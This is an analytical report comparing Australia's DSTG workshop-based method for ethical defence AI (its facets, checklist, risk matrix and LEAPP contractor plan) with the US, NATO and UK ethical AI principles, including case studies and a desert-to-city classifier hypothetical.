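# Australia's method for ethical AI in defence compared with the American, British and NATO principles

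## The four documents: who wrote them, and what authority they have

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to scan aerial imagery for targets, plan logistics, predict equipment failures and help with personnel decisions. Between 2020 and 2022, the US Department of Defense, NATO and the UK Ministry of Defence each adopted a short list of ethical principles for such systems. In February 2021, Australia's Department of Defence released a report from its research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), that deliberately offers questions and three project tools instead of principles. The four documents address largely the same concerns about the same technology but differ in authority. The three lists are commitments by the institutions that issued them, while the Australian document is a workshop report that does not commit anyone.

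### Why the existing law seemed insufficient

No armed force needed a new document to tell it to fight lawfully. International humanitarian law, which soldiers and lawyers also call the law of armed conflict, is the body of treaties and customary rules that governs how parties conduct hostilities. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), names its four core principles. Distinction obliges an attacker to separate combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires, and humanity forbids suffering beyond that. These rules apply to AI as they stand. The Defense Innovation Board, in *AI Principles*, pointed out in 2019 that the rules on attacks do not depend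 on the type of weapon, so adding software to a missile leaves the commander's duties where they were. (The Board is an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense.)

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, also requires its parties to review new weapons before using them. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Australia and the United Kingdom both carry out these Article 36 reviews. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews its weapons under its own policy.

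Such a review covers only whether a weapon is lawful, and much military AI is not a weapon. A program that ranks officers for promotion, for example, would not need a weapons review. The United States also had a directive on autonomous weapons from 2012, but it did not address broader uses of AI, as the Associated Press noted in Fortune's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020). The U.S. Department of Defense, in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, called its existing ethical framework enduring and technology-neutral, but argued that AI raises "new ethical ambiguities and risks".

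Responsibility is one of these. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a "responsibility gap" between systems that decide or recommend and the commanders who are responsible for them. For example, if software recommends a target, an officer approves it, and the strike hits a clinic, the officer may say that the screen showed a barracks, and the supplier may say that the officer was free to refuse.

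Machine-learning systems, which derive their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, can also fail in unforeseen ways. The Defense Innovation Board gave the example of an image classifier that confuses a turtle with a rifle, a mistake that a small child would not make. The Board thought it was still an open research question how best to test the newer forms of machine learning. Systems that go on learning in service are harder still to test, because they change somewhat after they have been tested. Skewed training data also produce biased results, which may put particular groups at a disadvantage, and the Board warned that people present such results as objective.

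Finally, speed makes human control harder to maintain. A ship under attack from hypersonic weapons may need defences that open fire faster than a person can react. The UK Ministry of Defence uses this example to argue against requiring live human supervision in every case. It still insists on "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but says this could be limits set in advance. The Board was more concerned that when two fast systems meet, an unintended engagement might grow into what it called a "flash war".

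Defence ministries had ethical concerns, but they also wanted to use AI soon, so all four documents are as much aids to adopting it as restraints on it. The Board hoped that stated principles would help the Pentagon repair its ties with universities and technology companies, which had weakened over thirty years, and would favour democratic over authoritarian norms for military AI. The British ministry feared losing public consent. Zoe Stanley-Lockman, an analyst writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, added in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (2021) that allied forces may be unable to operate together if their equipment rests on different legal and ethical assumptions. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020), the DSTG report, opens by warning that adopting AI late risks a military disadvantage and adopting it prematurely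 risks inadvertent harm.

### Principles and methods

In this report, a principle is a general statement of what an AI system, or the people responsible for it, must be or do, such as "reliable". It gives engineers a goal. A method is a set of steps and documents that a project team completes to find, assign and treat ethical risks, including a form that records who must deal with each risk. A team needs both, because someone has to apply the principles, and the team cannot list ethical risks without some idea of what counts as one.

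Devitt and colleagues say they chose a method because participants in the Australian workshop saw problems with existing principles. The principles varied in type and justification, could contradict one another, and needed a clear methodology and further governance to have any effect. The American Defense Innovation Board acknowledged that one of its own principles may override another in some contexts, but still proposed a list.

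### Three commitments and a workshop report

The American principles came first. In July 2018 the Department of Defense asked the Defense Innovation Board, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to start work on them. An internal working group from about 25 organisations, with some foreign partners, met monthly. Between January and April 2019 the Board held closed sessions with experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and public hearings at the last two. A federal government shutdown forced it to cancel the Harvard hearing. The experts ranged from AI researchers such as Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li to a representative of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials then scrutinised the draft.

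The Board said that those who took part in its consultation did not necessarily endorse the result. One of them, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, that she worried the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project". She objected that the word "appropriate", which describes the human judgment the principles require, is open to many interpretations.

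The Board could only advise. In its first recommendation, in October 2019, it asked the department to formalise the principles through official channels. The department did so on 21 February 2020, in somewhat different words, making them departmental policy. It announced the decision three days later and said the consultation had taken 15 months. The principles cover both combat and non-combat functions. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021) records that Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed in a May 2021 memorandum that they apply to all of the department's AI capabilities "of any scale". In August 2021 Stanley-Lockman still found no other country that had adopted ethical principles for AI in defence.

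The Australian report grew out of a workshop on AI ethics that Plan Jericho, an initiative of the Royal Australian Air Force, started to plan in 2018. DSTG and the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre joined as partners early in 2019. The workshop took place in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019, with 104 people from 45 organisations, including government agencies, universities, arms manufacturers such as BAE Systems and Thales, and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Participants could add ideas and evidence online for another 30 days, and the organisers consulted people within Defence before they finished the report. Some experts contributed to both the Australian and American consultations. The philosopher Seth Lazar of the Australian National University spoke in Canberra and attended one of the Board's expert sessions. Larry Lewis, of the American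 research organisation CNA, also spoke in Canberra and gave the Board an interview. The Australian consultation was still much less extensive than the American one. Devitt and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their results as those of a single workshop and recommending that more be held.

The report's title page carries a notice that it "does not represent an official position of Defence". The report has a copyright date of 2020, but the Australian Department of Defence (2021) released it on 16 February 2021, presenting its contents as findings from a workshop to support the "potential development" of policy. Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts, the air force's head of capability, said that applying the tools to projects such as the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft, would help Defence to explore autonomy. Stanley-Lockman reported a few months later that the tools were under internal review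 and already on trial. But a trial is voluntary, and the report did not require any Australian commander, project manager or contractor to use the method.

Devitt and colleagues could not compare their results with the NATO and British principles, which did not yet exist. Their appendix compares the results with Australia's civilian AI ethics principles, an engineering body's guidelines, two academic reviews and only one defence text, the American list. They used the wording that the Defense Innovation Board had recommended in 2019, and noted in a footnote that the list was adopted in February 2020. The Australian refusal to write a list was therefore a judgement on civilian principles and one military example.

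NATO's leaders agreed in London in 2019 to concentrate on seven emerging technologies, including AI. On 21 October 2021 the alliance's defence ministers agreed its first AI strategy, which includes six principles of responsible use (NATO, 2021). The full strategy is not public, so the Montreal AI Ethics Institute had to base its overview on NATO's summary. In that summary NATO says only that it developed the principles from its members' approaches and from work in international forums. It names no outside experts and mentions no hearings, so outsiders cannot judge the drafting as they can in the American case.

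NATO and its member states "commit" to ensuring that the AI applications they develop or consider for deployment accord with the six principles, which are to serve as "a baseline for Allies". NATO adds that some members already have their own principles. The commitment covers the United States and the United Kingdom as NATO members, but not Australia, which is outside the alliance. It is less clear how strongly the baseline binds members. The summary sets no penalty and assigns no body to check compliance, and in a later revision of the strategy NATO wrote that its members had "endorsed" the principles, which is a milder word than "commit".

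Britain had thus been party to NATO's list of principles for eight months before it published its own. In 2021 Stanley-Lockman classed the British position as still "emerging". Britain's main public text was then an introductory guide from the defence ministry's science laboratory, and no mechanism obliged anyone to follow it. The policy statement of 15 June 2022 changed that. The ministry had worked on it for 18 months with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that promoted trustworthy uses of data and AI. CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) describes a consultation of more than 100 people, deliberately including critics of defence. In some workshops, experts from universities, industry and the military invented future scenarios for military AI and discussed how a government might respond. The ministry also tested the draft principles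 on hypothetical cases.

An ethics advisory panel also scrutinised the drafting. Its members included professors of military ethics and Richard Moyes, a founder of Article 36, an organisation that shares its name with the treaty provision. The panel had met three times by the date of publication. It had no decision-making power and took no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons, the most disputed use. The British principles get their authority from the UK Ministry of Defence, which expects its teams to follow them in every use of AI, "from battlespace to back office", and throughout a system's life. The ministry made its second most senior civil servant responsible for overseeing the ethical framework, and required each of its main budget-holding organisations to have an officer accountable for putting AI ethics into practice.

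Even these three commitments are policy, not law. The British ministry and NATO both state that their principles do not affect or supersede existing legal obligations, and the U.S. Department of Defense describes its own as building on the law of war and existing treaties. An official who disregards a principle without breaking the law answers to the institution that adopted it, if that institution pursues the matter. Australian forces also had obligations, despite the DSTG report's low status. *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) records the country's commitment to Article 36 reviews of all new means and methods of warfare. But in 2021 Australia's Department of Defence had not stated, in its own name, the ethical standard it expected of military AI beyond what the law required.

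## The Australian method: five questions and three project tools

Devitt and colleagues wanted the 2019 Canberra workshop to give project teams something they could use at work. The workshop produced five questions, called facets, and 20 topics to consider under them. The organisers then wrote three tools: a checklist, a risk matrix and a plan for contractors to complete. The tools require a team to write down its ethical risks and put someone in charge of each. They do not set standards for what is ethically acceptable, so the team has to get those from elsewhere.

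### How the workshop produced its results

The organisers drew on Bayesian epistemology, a theory of how people should revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, for the idea that a group's conclusions are easier to defend when many different people test each claim independently. Participants therefore entered claims, or "hypotheses", on BetterBeliefs, an online platform somewhat like Reddit. Each hypothesis had to be a simple statement that a reasonable person could accept or reject. The organisers' sample was about whether airlines should allow any pets other than dogs in the cabin. Other users could vote on a hypothesis, attach evidence for or against it, and rate the quality of the evidence.

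Participants worked at eight tables, each with a different military setting, such as force protection, personnel or logistics. The organisers did not define AI for them. They left command out of the settings because it overlapped with the others, although they saw significant evidence that AI would affect command most.

Of the 104 people who attended, 56 used the platform. They entered 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, rated evidence 637 times and cast 964 votes. The platform then gave each hypothesis two scores. "Degree of belief" is the share of voters who agreed, from 0 to 1. "Weight of evidence" rises with the amount and quality of the supporting evidence, falls with refuting evidence, and has no upper limit. A hypothesis could become a basis for the report's topics only if it had:

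- a weight of evidence above 7
- a degree of belief above 0.8
- more than 2 items of evidence
- more than 11 contributors.

These thresholds were high for so little data. The average hypothesis had 2.7 items of evidence and between 11 and 12 votes, roughly the minimum for each. Some claims probably failed because few people had looked at them, rather than because anyone had found them wrong.

The thresholds also favoured agreement. A claim failed if a quarter of the voters rejected it, however good the evidence for it. If half the participants had thought a ship's defences may fire without human approval, half had disagreed, and each side had found good evidence, the claim would have scored 0.5 for belief and close to zero for evidence, and would have dropped out. This is a reasonable way to find common ground but a poor way to find the hard ethical questions, since informed people often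 disagree on those. Devitt and colleagues left the failed hypotheses out of their report, though they say these deserve further study.

They also call the data "patchy", note that it omits the speakers' contributions, and say that participants had little time. The evidence ranged from peer-reviewed papers to blog posts and Wikipedia articles. The organisers had put some hypotheses on the platform beforehand, including several adapted from the guidelines of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body. After the workshop, they combined the successful hypotheses with the views of Defence officials and existing ethical frameworks to produce the 20 topics. The topics are therefore only partly the participants' work.

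Kate Devitt, the lead author, also had an interest in the platform, BetterBeliefs. She had helped to design it at Queensland University of Technology and was chief executive of the company that licensed it. She discloses this thoroughly in an appendix, which adds that the workshop used the platform free of charge, that she told participants about her interest, and that a colleague handled any commercial enquiries. She still had a reason to want the platform to look useful, which makes the report's call for further workshops more important.

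### Five facets instead of principles

Participants had found existing principles inconsistent and of little use without a method, and the programme encouraged such objections. In one session the ethicist Derek Leben summarised the civilian principles, and the organisers then asked each table to look for evidence against them. Devitt and colleagues concluded that they should not recommend a single set of principles for Defence. They offered these questions and topics instead:

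| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | Command; education |
| Governance | How is AI controlled? | Confidence; effectiveness; human factors; integration; resilience; scope; transparency |
| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | Authority pathway; data subjects; misuse and risks; safety; sovereign capability; supply chain; testing and evaluation |
| Law | How can AI be used lawfully? | De-escalation; protected symbols and surrender |
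| Traceability | How are the actions of AI recorded? | Accountability; explainability |

On responsibility, participants asked who is in command when an AI system contributes to a decision. It might be the programmer, the official who bought the system, the person who deployed it or the person who relied on it. Devitt and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", M. C. Elish's term for a situation in which the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system.

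The topics under governance include confidence. If an image classifier labels an object a tank with 65 per cent confidence, that figure may mean only that "tank" is the most likely of the categories its developers trained it on, even if the object belongs to none of them. Participants thought that an AI system should also indicate whether it has a suitable category for the object. They had no settled view on how a commander should use such figures.

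Devitt and colleagues distinguish trust in competence from trust in integrity. People may trust Google to map the world well without trusting it not to abuse the information it holds. The same concern arises for Defence's own staff under the topic of data subjects. Personnel software might identify who made a critical comment in an anonymous survey by combining the survey with other records.

Under the law facet, the topic of protected symbols includes a proposal to use AI as a safeguard. A weapon that recognised a red cross could turn away from a hospital that its operators had misidentified, as American forces misidentified one in Afghanistan in 2015. But an enemy who knew about the software could paint red crosses on ammunition trucks. This would be unlawful, and designers would still have to expect it. Proportionality is not one of the law facet's two topics, although *A Method for Ethical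 AI in Defence* cites it as a reason why military AI needs separate treatment.

For traceability, participants wanted organisations to keep records so that, if something went wrong, they could "rewind" the decision and see which people and systems contributed to it.

Devitt and colleagues still included some principles. Their table of facets is headed "Ethical Principles and Topics emerging from the workshop", and some cross-references call the sections "Governable" and "Trusted", which look like remnants of a draft that had principles. The discussion of the topics also contains many general statements of what a system must be or do, which are effectively principles. For example, AI systems should be safe, and Defence should deploy them only after showing that they are effective. Devitt and colleagues declined to choose a definitive set of principles for Defence, which a workshop had no authority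 to do.

### The checklist, the risk matrix and the LEAPP

The checklist has six parts. A project team:

1. describes the military context in which it will use the AI
2. explains what types of decision the AI will support
3. explains how the AI will work with human operators, and how the design will prevent misuse
4. explains which ethical framework it will use
5. employs experts to guide development
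6. employs suitable techniques to verify and validate the system, meaning to check that it meets its specification and serves its purpose.

The list has no pass mark, so a team could complete the item on how its system works with operators even if its description was alarming. For the item on frameworks, a footnote refers the team to examples in the paper's appendix, which lists existing sets of principles. A team that follows the method therefore still has to choose its own principles, and two teams with similar systems could choose different ones.

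The risk matrix is a table with eight columns and a row for each activity in the project. Devitt and colleagues include one completed row, on bias:

| Column | What the team enters | The report's example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The work under way | "AI project activity" |
| Ethical issue | The issue that this work addresses | Unjust biases in the algorithm |
| Risk | The risk to the project's objectives if nobody addresses the issue | High |
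| Actions | Specific steps | Evaluate the bias and reduce it |
| Timeline | Dates | First and second quarters |
| Outcome | The intended result | Less risk to the project, for instance through more "stakeholder buy-in" |
| Assignee | Whoever is responsible | "Stakeholder #1" |
| Status | Progress so far | 50% complete |

Assigning each risk to someone, with a deadline, is useful because it partly remedies the responsibility gap, at least while a system is in development. The risk column is weaker because the team estimates the danger to the project, not to the people whom the system may harm. Biased software that ranks officers for promotion may harm many of them while the project finishes on time and within budget, and a manager who followed the instructions exactly could rate that risk as low. The example does not state whom the bias would hurt or how badly, and the benefit it gives for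 removing the bias is that stakeholders become more supportive. It is also unclear whether "50% complete" means that the team has removed half of the bias or done half of the planned tests.

For riskier programs there is the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, or LEAPP. Devitt and colleagues drafted it as a "data item description", a standard document that tells a contractor what a deliverable must contain. It has the firmest language in the report, with "shall" in almost every clause. The contractor must describe:

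- the settings in which the AI will work and the decisions it will make or support
- how it will work with human operators, and what will prevent its misuse
- the ethical frameworks behind the design, and the legal and ethical experts who advised on it
- the milestones at which the contractor will run legal and ethical tests, and the methods
- how it will supervise its subcontractors
- how it will decide what training operators and maintenance staff need
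- the methods by which it answered the five facet questions.

A LEAPP would also supply information for a weapon's Article 36 review. These reviews usually come late in a purchase, when changes are expensive, so it helps to start the plan during design. When the Australian Department of Defence released the report, the Chief Defence Scientist, Tanya Monro, similarly argued that ethical work should proceed in parallel with technical development.

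The draft is not ready for use, however. Contractors must produce a LEAPP when a program's ethical risk is "above a certain threshold", but Devitt and colleagues never set the threshold, and a team could not work it out from the matrix, which has no scale on which to place "High". The only applicable document the draft lists is "XXXX Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI". The Xs are a placeholder for a reference to a framework that Defence had not adopted, as Devitt and Copeland confirm. A contractor in 2021 would therefore have had no official standard to meet, although the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) do require adherence to values-based principles. The draft also requires contractors to describe only their methods for answering the facet questions, so they could leave out the answers. Devitt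 and colleagues label the draft an example and say that Defence and industry would comment on it before anyone considered it for contracts.

### Two published applications

Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) report in *Case Study* what they call the first formal application of the method. They applied it to an imagined command and control system based on Allied IMPACT, a research system that Australia, the United States, Britain and Canada built together. In Allied IMPACT, the operator calls a "play", as in American football, and the software proposes which vehicles to send and how. In a 2018 exercise, one operator used it to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles, each of which would normally need about four people. The imagined system is a later version, fit for deployment, that would also monitor the operator's voice and eye movements for signs of overload.

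Dianna Gaetjens, on secondment from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, had about eight weeks for the work. She read the documents, interviewed specialists, watched a demonstration, and considered the system under each of the 20 topics. The team used this work to develop seven scenarios of ethical risk but did not test them. She used an adapted version of the checklist but did not use the matrix or the LEAPP.

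The topics did bring out specific problems. It is unclear whether a busy operator should answer for the result if the software hides information that turns out to be vital, or if the operator sees a better course of action that the menu of plays does not include. Because several countries supplied components and did not fully disclose how they work, nobody could test the whole system exhaustively. Gaetjens and colleagues recommended that Defence develop an accountability framework for decisions made by or with AI, review its training, and adopt a policy on data for AI, but they had no time to check thoroughly whether such policies already existed. In the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Ethical AI within Defence* (2022), Gaetjens also cautioned designers that the most advanced technical solution may not be the best one for its user.

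The study was not independent, since Devitt was a co-author and one of the specialists interviewed, and DSTG published it. It is still quite critical of the method. Gaetjens and colleagues found that the method had too many topics for a small team and suggested rating each from 1 to 3 for relevance. They asked for a glossary, a guidebook with worked examples for each tool, and a clearer link between the facets and the tools. They also noticed that the accountability topic is about keeping records, and wanted the method to cover who answers for decisions and their outcomes.

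The other application is Athena AI, a commercial product meant to help soldiers avoid unlawful attacks. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) describe it in an article that shares its main title with the DSTG report. The system classifies people and objects in a camera's view, checks for signs of surrender or injury and for non-combatants and protected symbols, and alerts the operator that a person or object is not a lawful target.

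The developers started with scenarios from a former military legal officer. They then held workshops with philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists on how to express the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement in code. This work produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. Next they used the Open Data Institute's Data Ethics Canvas, a set of prompts about where data come from and what might go wrong with them. They entered the risks it revealed in an ethical risk matrix and reviewed them at each milestone, recording whether they had mitigated each risk, removed it through a design choice or still needed to monitor it.

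Roberson and colleagues arrange the outcomes by facet. For example, people remain responsible for decisions, and the developers can trace each neural network to its training data and test results. But these outcomes describe the design. The article gives no error rates and does not compare the product with a similar one developed without the method. Further testing was still under way, some of it by another team at DSTG.

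This study was even less independent. One author, Stephen Bornstein, worked for the company. Two others, Devitt and Jason Scholz, had written the DSTG method, and both worked for Trusted Autonomous Systems, the research centre that helped to run the Canberra workshop and worked with the company on the product. (Defence Connect, a trade publication, describes Devitt as the centre's former chief scientist.) More importantly, the Athena project began in 2018 and held its ethics workshops in 2019, and some of its techniques went into the DSTG tools. The project is therefore partly a source of the method, so its success cannot count as a separate test. It does show that a small company can maintain a risk matrix as part of its ordinary work.

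### Criticism, and the question of use in contracts

Stanley-Lockman, whom Devitt and Copeland quote, called the method "the clearest articulation of ethical AI for defense among the Indo-Pacific allies". She valued the tools because Defence could use them to check that contractors had acted on the ethical risks they identified. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) were less impressed when they examined the method together with two sets of American guidance in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*.

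Critics object that Devitt and colleagues do not show how to derive ethical requirements from the facets. An engineer cannot work out from the question "How can AI be trusted?" whether a classifier may overlook one civilian in a hundred or one in ten thousand. The critics also find no governance process to ensure that different users apply the method in the same way. They think the method does not give accountable officials the specific guidance they need.

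Blanchard and colleagues treat the facets as principles and count Australia among the countries that had issued defence AI principles. This is a misreading, though the heading of that table makes it understandable. The misreading does not weaken their objection, because an engineer can derive even less from a question than from a principle.

The Athena project supports these criticisms. Its developers arrived at usable requirements through workshops with lawyers and philosophers and a 70-page framework, but the DSTG tools do not explain how to produce such a framework. A team without such experts would have little to put in the forms. The objection about repeatability is more open to dispute. Gaetjens and colleagues thought the method's flexibility was a strength, and advised users to select the parts that suit their system. That makes sense for early research, where the aim is to notice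 problems. It is harder to defend when Defence must decide whether to accept a contractor's product, because the contractor could select the parts that favour its product.

The method's developers do not appear to have published a reply. Devitt and Copeland had defended it in 2021, on narrower grounds. They said it makes people accountable for considering ethical risks, assigning them and deciding how to reduce them. They also wrote that Australia needed a policy framework to define its legal and ethical requirements, which nearly concedes the critics' main point in advance.

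It is also unclear whether Defence ever used the tools in its purchasing. When the report came out, iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI* said that projects could soon be subject to the checklist, which was then under internal review. No result of that review seems to be public. As evidence of uptake, Devitt and Copeland cite Athena AI, the Allied IMPACT study and a trial in a research programme with allied countries. None of these is a Defence contract that required a LEAPP. No such contract is publicly known, though some may exist, since the documents attached to defence contracts are not always public. Roberson and colleagues, who favour the method, did not expect voluntary use to be enough and concluded that responsible innovation in defence would require mandates, for instance in the rules for buying and testing equipment.

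## The American, NATO and British principles set against the Australian questions

The three lists agree on most subjects. All of them require people to remain responsible for AI, understand it, test it and reduce its biases, and the Australian facets raise the same subjects as questions. The main differences concern the law, switching a system off, the people it affects, and what a team must do before moving it to a new setting.

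### What the three lists contain

The American text of February 2020, which appears in JAIC's *A Closer Look*, has five principles. (JAIC, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was the Pentagon office that coordinated work on them.)

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
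- Traceable: relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the department designs systems so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

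NATO has six:

- Lawfulness: the alliance and its members develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where these apply.
- Responsibility and accountability: they apply appropriate judgment and care, and humans are clearly responsible.
- Explainability and traceability: AI is appropriately understandable and transparent, and NATO or its members have ways to verify and validate it.
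- Reliability: AI has explicit, well-defined use cases, and testing covers its safety, security and robustness in them, including through certification.
- Governability: AI serves its intended functions and allows appropriate human-machine interaction, and people can detect unintended consequences and take steps such as switching it off.
- Bias mitigation: they take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in AI and in data sets.

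The UK Ministry of Defence has five, each with a longer explanation that contains most of the specific demands:

- Human-centricity: teams assess a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life.
- Responsibility: it is clear which humans answer for a system and its outcomes, and how they control it.
- Understanding: relevant people appropriately understand the system and its outputs, and designers build in the means for this.
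- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible proactively reduce the risk of unintended biases and harms, including when a system learns or moves to a new use.
- Reliability: systems are demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The table shows where each document deals with each subject.

| Subject | United States | NATO | United Kingdom | Australian facet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility | Responsibility |
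| Law | Foundation outside the list | Lawfulness | Foundation outside the list | Law |
| Understanding and records | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding | Traceability; also governance (transparency) |
| Testing and safety | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability | Trust (safety; testing and evaluation); also governance (effectiveness) |
| Switching off | Governable | Governability | Not explicit | Not explicit; governance covers control in general |
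| Bias | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation | A sub-point of trust (supply chain) |
| Respect for everyone affected | None | None | Human-centricity | None; trust covers Defence's own staff (data subjects) |
| Escalation | In the 2019 draft only | None | None | Law (de-escalation) |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | None | None | None | Trust (sovereign capability) |

Lucy Suchman's objection to the word "appropriate" applies to all three lists, since each uses it to define how well people must understand a system. The British ministry at least explains what the word might mean, saying that personnel may need to know a system's limits, how it can fail, and when they should not use it.

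### From the Board's draft to the American text, and on to NATO

The Defense Innovation Board's 2019 draft made human beings responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems. The adopted text makes the department's personnel responsible for development, deployment and use, but omits outcomes. If an officer used a targeting aid carefully and it still picked out the wrong truck, some human would be responsible for the result under the draft. Under the adopted principle, the officer would be responsible for how he or she used the aid, but it is unclear whether anyone would be responsible for the result, although military law may settle that.

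The department's other changes weakened the Board's text in some places and strengthened it in others. The Board wanted the department to "avoid" bias that would inadvertently harm people, whereas the department promised to "minimize" bias, with no mention of harm. That duty is weaker, but it also covers bias that has not hurt anyone. The Board's traceability principle was about what technical experts understand, and the adopted one is about what "relevant personnel" understand, who may include the operator. The department also replaced "should" with "will", dropped a reference to "escalatory" behaviour as a reason to shut a system down, and changed a system's "domain of use" to its "uses". This last change matters for the classifier discussed below.

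NATO's principles clearly draw on the American list. Both texts contain the phrases "appropriate levels of judgment and care", "explicit, well-defined" and "detect and avoid unintended consequences". The word "care" is not in the Board's draft, so NATO's text must draw on the adopted version or something derived from it. It may also draw on the draft, because both include testing for "robustness" and refer to "disengagement or deactivation", and the adopted American text does neither. NATO's main additions are lawfulness, explainability, accountability and certification.

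The British wording is much more independent, although Britain had already accepted NATO's. Its responsibility principle also restores the requirement of accountability for outcomes, which the Americans had removed.

### Differences that matter

In an appendix to the DSTG report, Devitt and colleagues compare their facets with the Board's draft. They match responsibility with "responsible", governance with "governable", trust with both "equitable" and "reliable", and traceability with "traceable". They enter "No equivalent" for law. Stanley-Lockman called this difference partly superficial, because the American principles assume compliance with the law. She is right about the legal obligation, since none of the lists changes what the law requires.

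Including law among the questions can still affect a project, because engineers then have to consider it themselves instead of leaving it entirely to the lawyers. But Devitt and colleagues point out that software can follow a legal rule only if someone can state it precisely enough to encode, and that many laws are unclear even to people.

The American principles make the firmest commitment on switching off, since the department will build in the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. NATO gives this only as an example of the steps that people must be able to take. The UK Ministry of Defence requires clearly defined means of human control but does not mention an off switch, so a British team might argue that limits set in advance are enough. The Australian governance facet includes resilience, the ability to foresee, contain and recover from abnormal situations. Containing a fault may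 well involve switching the system off, but Devitt and colleagues do not require it.

Only the British ministry requires respect for everyone a system affects, including "targets of military action". The meaning of respect is not obvious for people whom soldiers may lawfully kill, but the ministry explains that teams must consider the effects on people, make them as positive as possible, and give priority to human life "while taking account of military necessity". This allows attacks, but a team assessing a targeting system should still consider the people it will target, for instance whether the system would detect that they were surrendering. NATO's lawfulness principle also protects these people, but only as far as humanitarian and human rights law does.

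The British ministry adds that it may be unethical to use a system whose harms outweigh its benefits, and that it may also be unethical not to use AI. The Australian workshop had a similar idea, which Devitt and colleagues illustrate with the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew mistook it for a fighter. The ship's computers showed a civilian signal, but several of the crew remembered a military one. Software that clearly showed the captain the conflicting evidence might have prevented the attack, if there had been time to read it. The American and NATO lists contain no comparable argument that AI could make conduct more ethical.

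The American, British and NATO lists each have a separate principle on bias. The DSTG report covers bias under its supply chain topic, where participants asked for scrutiny of every stage of development, from the data sets onwards. They took the standard of fairness from Australia's civilian principles, but noted that Defence may not be able to disclose as much about its data. Bias still has some prominence in the method because it is the only completed example in the risk matrix.

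Two Australian topics are missing from all three lists. One is sovereign capability, where participants worried that reliance on overseas suppliers would leave Defence with proprietary systems subject to American arms-export rules. This concern is partly about industrial policy, but it is also ethical, because a force that cannot inspect a system will find it hard to answer for what the system does. Its absence from the American list is unsurprising. Stanley-Lockman, who found the same concern in France, warned that this concern could conflict with cooperation between allies and with purchases that make them dependent on the United States.

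On de-escalation, participants suggested that uncrewed aircraft might make crises less dangerous, because shooting one down kills nobody. Devitt and colleagues cite President Trump's statement that he called off a strike on Iran in June 2019 because about 150 deaths would not be proportionate to the loss of a drone. They do not vouch for his account. The Board had worried about the opposite danger, a "flash war". After the department cut the word "escalatory", no adopted principle mentioned either possibility.

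### A difference of degree

The lists also contain parts of a method. NATO promises to carry out risk or impact assessments before it deploys AI, to have test centres develop best practices, and to work towards security audits that "stress-test" systems. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to define who owns each risk, set performance thresholds, and review and test them regularly. It also requires that either the system or its outputs can be audited to a level that satisfies the people accountable for it. The American list contains the least method, though it requires testing and auditable documentation.

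The Australian report adds forms for teams to fill in. One records who owns a risk, although Defence has not instructed teams to use it. British teams must record the same information, but their policy statement does not include a form for it.

### An illustration: a classifier trained in the desert and sent to a city

In a hypothetical case, an image classifier flags vehicles for a commander. Its developers trained it on aerial pictures of desert, where most vehicles stand alone on sand. The force then uses it in a city, where it mistakes delivery vans half hidden by awnings and shadows for military trucks.

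Under the American principles, the answer depends largely on how the department defined the classifier's use. If the use was "finding vehicles in open desert", the city is outside it, and the department must define and test a new use. If it was "finding vehicles from the air", the old tests may formally be enough, though the Board's phrase "domain of use" would have made this broader definition harder to defend. Either way, personnel must exercise judgment and care, and the department must be able to switch the classifier off when it starts to flag vans. Investigators should later find auditable data records, which would show that all the pictures came from the desert. But the principles do not name an official who must approve the move.

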